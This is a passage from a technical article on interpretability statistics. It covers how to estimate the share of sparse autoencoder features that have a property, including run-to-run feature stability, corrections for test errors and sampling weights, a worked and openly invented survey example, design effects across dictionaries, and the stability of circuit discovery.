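The limits in the last row assume that each unstable feature recurred in four other runs, the most that the definition allows. If they recurred less often, their weights would be even larger. (The table also omits features of intermediate stability, so it illustrates the effect and does not estimate prevalence for the whole dictionary.)

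A researcher who discards unstable features as noise would conclude that descriptions mentioning phrases are about three times as common as those mentioning substrings. Keeping the unstable features and weighting the sample reverses the order. This reversal depends heavily on the unstable features, which make up 13 per cent of the sample but about 75 per cent of the total weight. A survey that uses these weights should therefore test extra unstable features.

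Unstable features also matter less to the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from the SAE's reconstruction, removing stable features harmed both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. A prevalence weighted by effect would therefore depend mainly on stable features, and correcting for instability would probably change it less than it would change an unweighted prevalence.

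Training 96 SAEs is often impractical. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) predicts stability from six statistics of a single run, such as how crowded a feature's neighbourhood is. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.869, meaning they ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one about 87 per cent of the time. This ranking would help a researcher stratify a sample by likely stability. It isn't enough for weighting, which needs accurate probabilities because small errors in a probability near zero cause large errors in the weight.

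### Where features stop behaving like fish

Unstable features may not keep the same identity from one run to the next, as a marked fish does when a biologist catches it again. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of these features lie mostly in a limited part of the activation space, called a subspace. This subspace is much the same in every run, but each run describes it with a different set of directions.

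Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this could happen in an artificial dataset with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run. Features from the plane recurred only about 25 per cent of the time, because each run learned different directions within it. If each run learned 20 directions in the plane, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate for the plane would be about 80 features. They don't claim that all unstable features in real models arise this way.

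Paulo and Belrose's nine runs may be a sign of the same thing. The share of features unique to one run fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted much better than one that falls to zero. If the features came from a fixed list, even an infinite one, the expected share of new features would eventually fall to zero. If the share levels off above zero permanently, every run must include some features drawn from a continuous range. Nine runs are too few to establish this, because a long list of rare features could produce a similar curve.

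Changing the dictionary size is another way to test whether all underlying features are equally easy to find. If they were, doubling the size of both dictionaries would double the share of features they have in common. Paulo and Belrose found that the share fell as dictionaries grew. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features fell from 22 to 9 per cent at one layer of GPT-2 but rose from 6 to 47 per cent at one layer of Pythia-160M. A larger dictionary might include rarer features that are harder to find twice, or it might split existing features in arbitrary ways.

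*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* suggests that larger dictionaries both find information that smaller ones missed and split features that smaller ones already had. The paper added features from a larger GPT-2 SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. Features without a close counterpart in the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so they carried information that it had missed. Those with a close counterpart usually made it worse, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. A capture-recapture estimate would make sense for the missed information, but not for features that the larger dictionary had split.

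Low agreement can also come from a dictionary that is too large. In one synthetic test, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on data that had only 80 true ones. The learned features had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true features, but only 0.77 with the features from other runs. The SAEs had more than one good candidate for some true features, and different runs learned different candidates. Lincoln-Petersen would estimate a total of more than 160 features, over twice the real number.

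The estimates also depend on what counts as a recapture. Li recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have similar directions and how many have nearly the same effect when ablated. If only half of the shared features in the Llama SAEs passed the ablation test, the estimated total would double from 437,000 to about 874,000.

Finally, the runs may not be independent. Runs that use the same text will all miss concepts absent from it. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Agreement between those SAEs could therefore overstate how often a feature would recur with a different seed, and make the estimated total too low.

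### Two views of what a dictionary contains

On one view, the model has a definite list of features and each dictionary captures part of it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) develops this idea mathematically. It assumes a large, unknown number of basic directions, or atoms, and shows that under certain conditions a dictionary too small to hold them all will still approximately recover some. It predicts that, as SAEs grow, more and more features from the smaller ones will reappear in every larger one, and that SAEs trained on different text will share the atoms common to both. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) make a similar assumption in *SynthSAEBench*. They recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 features on artificial data with 16,384, reasoning that SAEs for language models always have fewer features than the unknown true number.

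Song and colleagues also adapt a theorem that gives conditions for a unique dictionary. Suppose that every activation is an exact combination of at most $k$ directions, that different combinations never produce the same activation, and that the data include enough of the possible combinations. Then any two dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly with $k$ features per activation must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their features. Real SAEs leave some reconstruction error, and nobody can check whether the data include enough combinations, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that two SAEs will learn the same features in practice.

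Song and colleagues nonetheless argue that high consistency is achievable. Their best SAEs on Pythia-160M reached an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 between paired features. They chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so this figure doesn't show what is typical. It is an average similarity, so it does not mean that 80 per cent of features recurred.

Paulo and Belrose take the opposing view that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up the activation space and that other ways are equally valid. They call an SAE's features "a pragmatically useful decomposition". *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* defines canonical units as unique, complete and impossible to break down further. It argues that SAE features are neither complete nor indivisible, but leaves open whether another method could find canonical units.

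The evidence fits a mixture of a fixed list and arbitrary choices. About half of the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' main dictionaries recur almost every time, as members of a fixed list would. This stability largely disappeared when they trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, so it depends on what the model has learned. The unstable features look more like arbitrary choices within a shared region. Even the stable features don't fully fit a fixed list, because a feature can recur reliably at one dictionary size and split into several at another.

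If a model has a true list of features, prevalence is the share of them that have the property. Weighting each feature found by one over its chance of being found brings an estimate closer to that share, but the estimate covers only features that the training method can find. Researchers should also report how many new features they expect another run to add. If that number is still a third of a dictionary, as it was after nine runs on Pythia-160M, more runs could change the weighted prevalence a lot.

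If there is no true list of features, the 437,000 isn't an estimate of anything in the model, and there is no reason to weight rare features more heavily. Prevalence then depends on both the model and how its dictionary was trained, including the dictionary's size and the text used. Differences between training runs add random error, which a researcher can measure by surveying dictionaries from several runs. For example, if surveys of three runs gave 18, 21 and 24 per cent, the average would be 21 per cent with a standard error of 1.7 points. A random sample of 1,000 features from one of these dictionaries would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, but this would not include the variation between runs.

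## Combining the corrections in one survey

A survey of features usually needs several of these corrections at once, and they interact. No published survey appears to have applied them all, so the example below is invented. It shows how the estimate and its interval change at each step.

### The invented survey

The dictionary has 65,536 features, all alive. A feature has the property if ablating it changes the meaning of the model's continuation on at least 1 per cent of the passages in a fixed corpus where the feature is active. Each test battery uses 50 passages from the corpus where the feature is active. The model continues each passage with and without the feature, and a language-model judge compares the two continuations. A battery flags the feature if the judge detects a change in meaning on any passage.

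The researcher draws 200 features at random from each of three frequency bands and runs four batteries on each feature, with new passages every time. The researcher also validates a random 40 of the 200 features in each band, using 1,000 further passages per feature and having people check every change the judge reports. The example assumes that validation makes no mistakes.

| Band | Features | Sampled | Flagged at least once | Flagged twice or more | Validated | Validated and has the property |
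|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely active | 50,000 | 200 | 29 | 8 | 40 | 4 |
| Sometimes active | 13,000 | 200 | 50 | 18 | 40 | 10 |
| Often active | 2,536 | 200 | 84 | 35 | 40 | 20 |

Validation found 34 features with the property and 86 without it. The batteries had flagged the features with the property in 41 of 136 tests, so the detection probability $d$ is about 0.30. They had flagged the features without it in 7 of 344 tests, so the false-alarm rate $a$ is about 0.02 per battery.

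### One correction at a time

The batteries flagged 163 of the 600 features at least once, a raw share of 27.2 per cent. Weighting each band by its size lowers this to 17.6 per cent.

The next correction is for false alarms. A rate of 2 per cent per battery sounds harmless, but every feature faces four batteries, so about 7.9 per cent of features without the property will get at least one flag. If the batteries never missed a feature with the property, the corrected share would be

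$$\frac{0.1765 - 0.0789}{1 - 0.0789} = 10.6\%$$

But the batteries do miss some. With a detection probability of 0.30, four batteries flag only about 76 per cent of the features that have the property. Putting that figure in the denominator gives

$$\frac{0.1765 - 0.0789}{0.7619 - 0.0789} = 14.3\%$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction applied to the whole series of four batteries. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (Bayer, Fay and Graubard, 2022) uses the same formula for disease surveys with sampling weights. If the error rates are the same in every band, weighting before or after the correction gives the same estimate. If the rates differ between bands, the researcher has to correct each band separately and then combine the results.

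| Step | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw share | 27.2% | 1.8 points | 23.6 to 30.7 |
| Add sampling weights | 17.6% | 2.0 points | 13.7 to 21.6 |
| Correct for false alarms only | 10.6% | 3.1 points | 4.6 to 16.6 |
| Correct for missed cases too | 14.3% | 4.1 points | 6.2 to 22.4 |
| Fit everything jointly | 14.7% | 2.7 points | 9.4 to 19.9 |

The step-by-step result is not very precise. Its standard error is 4.1 points using all 600 features, slightly worse than the 3.9 points that the 120 validated features alone would give. The joint fit in the last row is much more precise with the same data.

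### Fitting the errors jointly

The step-by-step correction records only whether a feature was ever flagged, which throws away the difference between one flag and three. The joint model keeps the full count. If band $h$ has prevalence $\psi_h$, the probability that an unvalidated feature in it gets $y$ flags from four batteries is

$$\Pr(y) = \binom{4}{y}\left[\psi_h\, d^{\,y}(1-d)^{4-y} + (1-\psi_h)\, a^{y}(1-a)^{4-y}\right]$$

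For a validated feature, only the term for its known status applies. The researcher finds the values of $d$, $a$ and the three prevalences that jointly make all the data most probable, and then averages the prevalences, weighting each by its band's share of the dictionary.

In this fit, a rarely active feature has about a 38 per cent chance of having the property if it has one flag and about a 93 per cent chance if it has two, but the step-by-step method treats the two cases alike.

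*Generalized Site Occupancy Models Allowing for False Positive and False Negative Errors* (Royle and Link, 2006) uses a model with the same two terms but no validated cases. Observers recorded Song Sparrows at 52 per cent of 50 roadside stops over 11 visits, and the ordinary occupancy estimate was also 52 per cent. A model with a false-alarm rate of only 1.9 per cent per visit lowered the estimate to 41 per cent. Part of that drop could come from stops where sparrows were present but hard to detect. Validated cases reduce this ambiguity.

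Separate corrections can count the same error twice. Three mistakes are easy to make:

- **Running an ordinary occupancy model on flags that include false alarms.** Fitted to each band of this survey, the ordinary model gives a weighted prevalence of 29 per cent, about twice the joint estimate.
- **Correcting for missed cases after Rogan-Gladen.** The 14.3 per cent already allows for them through the 76 per cent in the denominator. Dividing by 0.76 again would give about 19 per cent. Prediction-powered inference also corrects for both kinds of error, so an occupancy correction should not follow it either.
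- **Weighting twice.** The joint fit estimates each band separately, so the weights belong only in the final average. A model with one prevalence for the whole sample needs them inside the likelihood instead.

*Occupancy modeling species–environment relationships with non‐ignorable survey designs* (Irvine, Rodhouse and colleagues, 2018) puts the weights inside the likelihood for bat surveys. In the paper's simulations, this removed the bias from unequal selection, but the standard errors were unreliable when many sites came from outside the random sample, probably because the weights varied a lot and the samples were small.

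The validated features allow a partial check of the joint model's assumptions. With a detection probability of 0.30, of the 34 features with the property, the batteries should miss about 8 every time. If they had missed 20, detection would vary widely between features, and the model would need another class of features. Validation can also be wrong. *Modeling of the multiple detection methods design*, an appendix to an ecological study, covers a confirming method that never gives a false positive but sometimes misses a true case. With such a method, a feature that fails validation may still have the property.

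### Carrying the uncertainty through

The final interval is 10.5 points wide, compared with 7.9 for the weighted share and 7.1 for the raw one. The two narrower intervals show how well the survey estimates the share of features that get flagged, not the share that have the property, so they are not more accurate.

About 42 per cent of the joint estimate's variance comes from sampling 600 features instead of examining the whole dictionary. This part would remain even if the researcher knew the status of every sampled feature. Another 34 per cent comes from not knowing which flags are right, and the remaining 24 per cent comes from uncertainty about $d$ and $a$.

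An interval can be useless if it leaves out the last two parts and the correction itself. Bayer and colleagues simulated weighted surveys using a test with 95 per cent sensitivity. When the test's specificity was below 100 per cent, 95 per cent intervals that ignored its errors almost never contained the true prevalence. Intervals from the researchers' own method nearly always contained it, but were sometimes 12 percentage points wide.

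Even a test with no known errors adds uncertainty. Bayer and colleagues reanalysed a national survey of COVID-19 antibodies with 8,058 participants. The test used had made no mistakes on 56 known positives and 300 known negatives. Treating it as perfect gave an interval for prevalence of 3.0 to 7.4 per cent. Allowing for the limited number of known positives and negatives widened the interval to 2.6 to 7.5 per cent.

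A bootstrap over features is the simplest way to calculate an interval that accounts for all these corrections. The researcher draws a new sample of features with replacement from each band, keeping 40 validated and 160 unvalidated, then refits the whole model and recalculates the weighted prevalence. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. Each feature must keep all four of its battery results, because results for the same feature are related. Each repeat must also redo every step, because holding $d$ and $a$ at their first estimates would leave out a quarter of the variance.

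The bootstrap works badly when an important count is zero. If validation had found no false alarms, a step-by-step bootstrap would find none in any resample and would treat the false-alarm rate as zero. A Bayesian model avoids this by starting with a range of plausible values for each unknown. It then draws many sets of values in proportion to how well they fit both the data and those starting ranges, and calculates the prevalence from each set. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* gives a short recipe for a single test. The recipe draws pairs of values for the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, based on the validation counts, and rejects any pair in which the false-alarm rate is higher.

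The order of the corrections can affect the interval even when it barely affects the estimate. In the Santa Clara antibody survey, demographic weighting turned 50 positive results into the equivalent of 94. The original analysis weighted first and then corrected for test errors, which gave an estimate of 2.75 per cent with an interval of 2.0 to 3.5. When *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* reversed the order, the estimate was 2.81 per cent with an interval of 1.7 to 3.9. Treating the 94 as observed positives makes the data look more informative than they are.

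The Santa Clara team later revised its analysis with a bootstrap, which gave an interval of 0.7 to 1.8 per cent, according to *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020). *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) obtained 0.3 to 2.4 per cent, mainly by allowing the test's error rates to vary between laboratories. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, recommend a hierarchical model that estimates how much the error rates vary between experiments. A researcher who takes a judge's error rates from another dictionary should also widen the interval, because those rates may vary between dictionaries.

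### More features or more batteries

In the earlier example with no false alarms, four batteries per feature gave the most precise estimate for a fixed number of tests. The best number can change when there is also a false-alarm rate to estimate.

The invented survey used 2,400 battery tests. The table compares its design with two alternatives under the joint model, with the features divided equally between the bands.

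| Features × batteries | Standard error, no validation | Standard error, 120 features validated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 × 2 | About 9 points | 2.8 points |
| 600 × 4 | 4.8 points | 2.7 points |
| 300 × 8 | 3.5 points | 2.8 points |

Without validation, both error rates have to be estimated from the pattern of flags, and two batteries per feature are far too few for that. Testing half as many features with eight batteries each works better. Similarly, *Designing occupancy studies when false-positive detections occur* (Clement, 2016) found that false positives raise the recommended number of repeat surveys when a study uses a single method with certain and uncertain detections. It also found that planning for a pessimistic detection probability avoids poor designs.

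With 120 validated features, it hardly matters how effort is split between testing more features and running more batteries on each. If validating one feature takes as much effort as 20 batteries, the 120 validations double the total effort. Spending that extra effort on another 600 features with four batteries each would reduce the standard error from 4.8 to 3.4 points, whereas validation reduces it to 2.7. Validation also protects against faults that more of the same tests would repeat.

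### Beyond one dictionary

The interval of 9.4 to 19.9 per cent applies to one dictionary. A claim about "SAEs of this model" also covers dictionaries that nobody has trained yet. Features from the same dictionary share its random seed, training text and settings, so they form what statisticians call a cluster. For the wider claim, a thousand features from one SAE are a sample of only one cluster.

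The design effect measures how much clustering increases the variance compared with the same number of independent features. If each cluster contributes $m$ features,

$$\text{deff} = 1 + (m-1)\,\rho_c$$

where $\rho_c$ is the intracluster correlation, the degree to which features from the same dictionary resemble each other in having or lacking the property. It equals the variance of the true prevalence between dictionaries divided by $\pi(1-\pi)$. Dividing the number of features by the design effect gives the number of independent features that would be equally informative.

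Suppose that prevalence averages 20 per cent across dictionaries, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Then $\rho_c = 0.0025/0.16$, or about 0.016. Although this value is small, sampling 1,000 features from one dictionary gives a design effect of 16.6.

| 1,000 features from | Design effect | Equivalent independent features | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dictionary | 16.6 | 60 | 5.2 points |
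| 10 dictionaries | 2.5 | 393 | 2.0 points |
| 50 dictionaries | 1.3 | 771 | 1.4 points |

The usual formula for a random sample gives a standard error of 1.3 points in all three cases. Testing more features from the same dictionary barely helps, because even testing all of them would give only as much information about the wider claim as 64 independent features. Researchers also can't estimate $\rho_c$ from one dictionary, so they need at least a few dictionaries, preferably ten or more.

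Dictionaries differ in which features they contain. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on between 5 million and 50 million tokens and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2.2 per cent of features had a close match in the reference dictionary at 5 million tokens, and 28.9 per cent did at 50 million. Low overlap doesn't prove that prevalence varies, because two dictionaries could have no features in common and still have the same proportion with a property. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' other configurations, average automated interpretation scores stayed between 0.70 and 0.72 as the training data increased a hundredfold. The design effect depends on how much the proportion varies between dictionaries, which researchers have to measure separately for each property.

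If a researcher surveys every layer, the layers are strata and add no uncertainty of their own. If the researcher picks three layers out of 26 and generalises to the rest, the layers are clusters, and three is a very small sample. Generalising across models is harder still, because nobody draws models at random from a list.

### Evidence from circuit discovery

Research on circuits indicates how much mechanistic results can vary with data and settings. A circuit is a small set of connections within a model that accounts for a particular behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first released in 2025, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard repeatedly searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three simple language tasks.

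They made 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts for each case and repeated the whole search on each. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72 per cent of their connections. Agreement was higher with newly generated prompts (0.79) and paraphrased ones (0.80).

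Settings could matter even more. For one task on the instruction-tuned Llama model, changing how the method averaged scores and what it substituted for the original activations produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical one was only 0.09. Some of this instability comes from cut-offs. The circuits in that comparison had between 10 and 33 connections, so a few connections near the cut-off could change the overlap a lot. But the underlying effects also varied across prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was typically about half the mean, and for a fast approximation of that effect it was often larger than the mean.

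The same problem arises whenever a researcher averages a feature's effect over some passages and applies a threshold. The share of features above the threshold may be steadier than the list of them, because features that move up can offset those that move down, but this should be checked. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. A prevalence survey could similarly resample the passages and report how much both the share and the list change.

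### What a reader needs in order to check a prevalence

Someone with the following facts could repeat most of the calculations in this section for a published survey.

| Fact to look for | What it protects |
|---|---|
| The property's threshold, text and rule for unresolved cases | The definition of what the survey counts |
| The number of dead or excluded features, and when the researcher removed them | The denominator |
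| How the researcher drew the features, with the size of each stratum and its sample | The sampling weights |
| The number of features flagged zero, one, two or more times in each stratum | The correction for missed cases |
| Whether batteries share passages, generators or judges | The assumption that repeated tests are independent |
| How the researcher chose the validated features, with counts of both kinds of error | The correction for false alarms |
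| Which quantities the researcher fitted jointly | Against correcting one error twice |
| What the bootstrap resampled, or what the Bayesian model assumed at the start | The width of the interval |
| The number of seeds, layers and models, with a separate result for each | Any claim beyond one dictionary |
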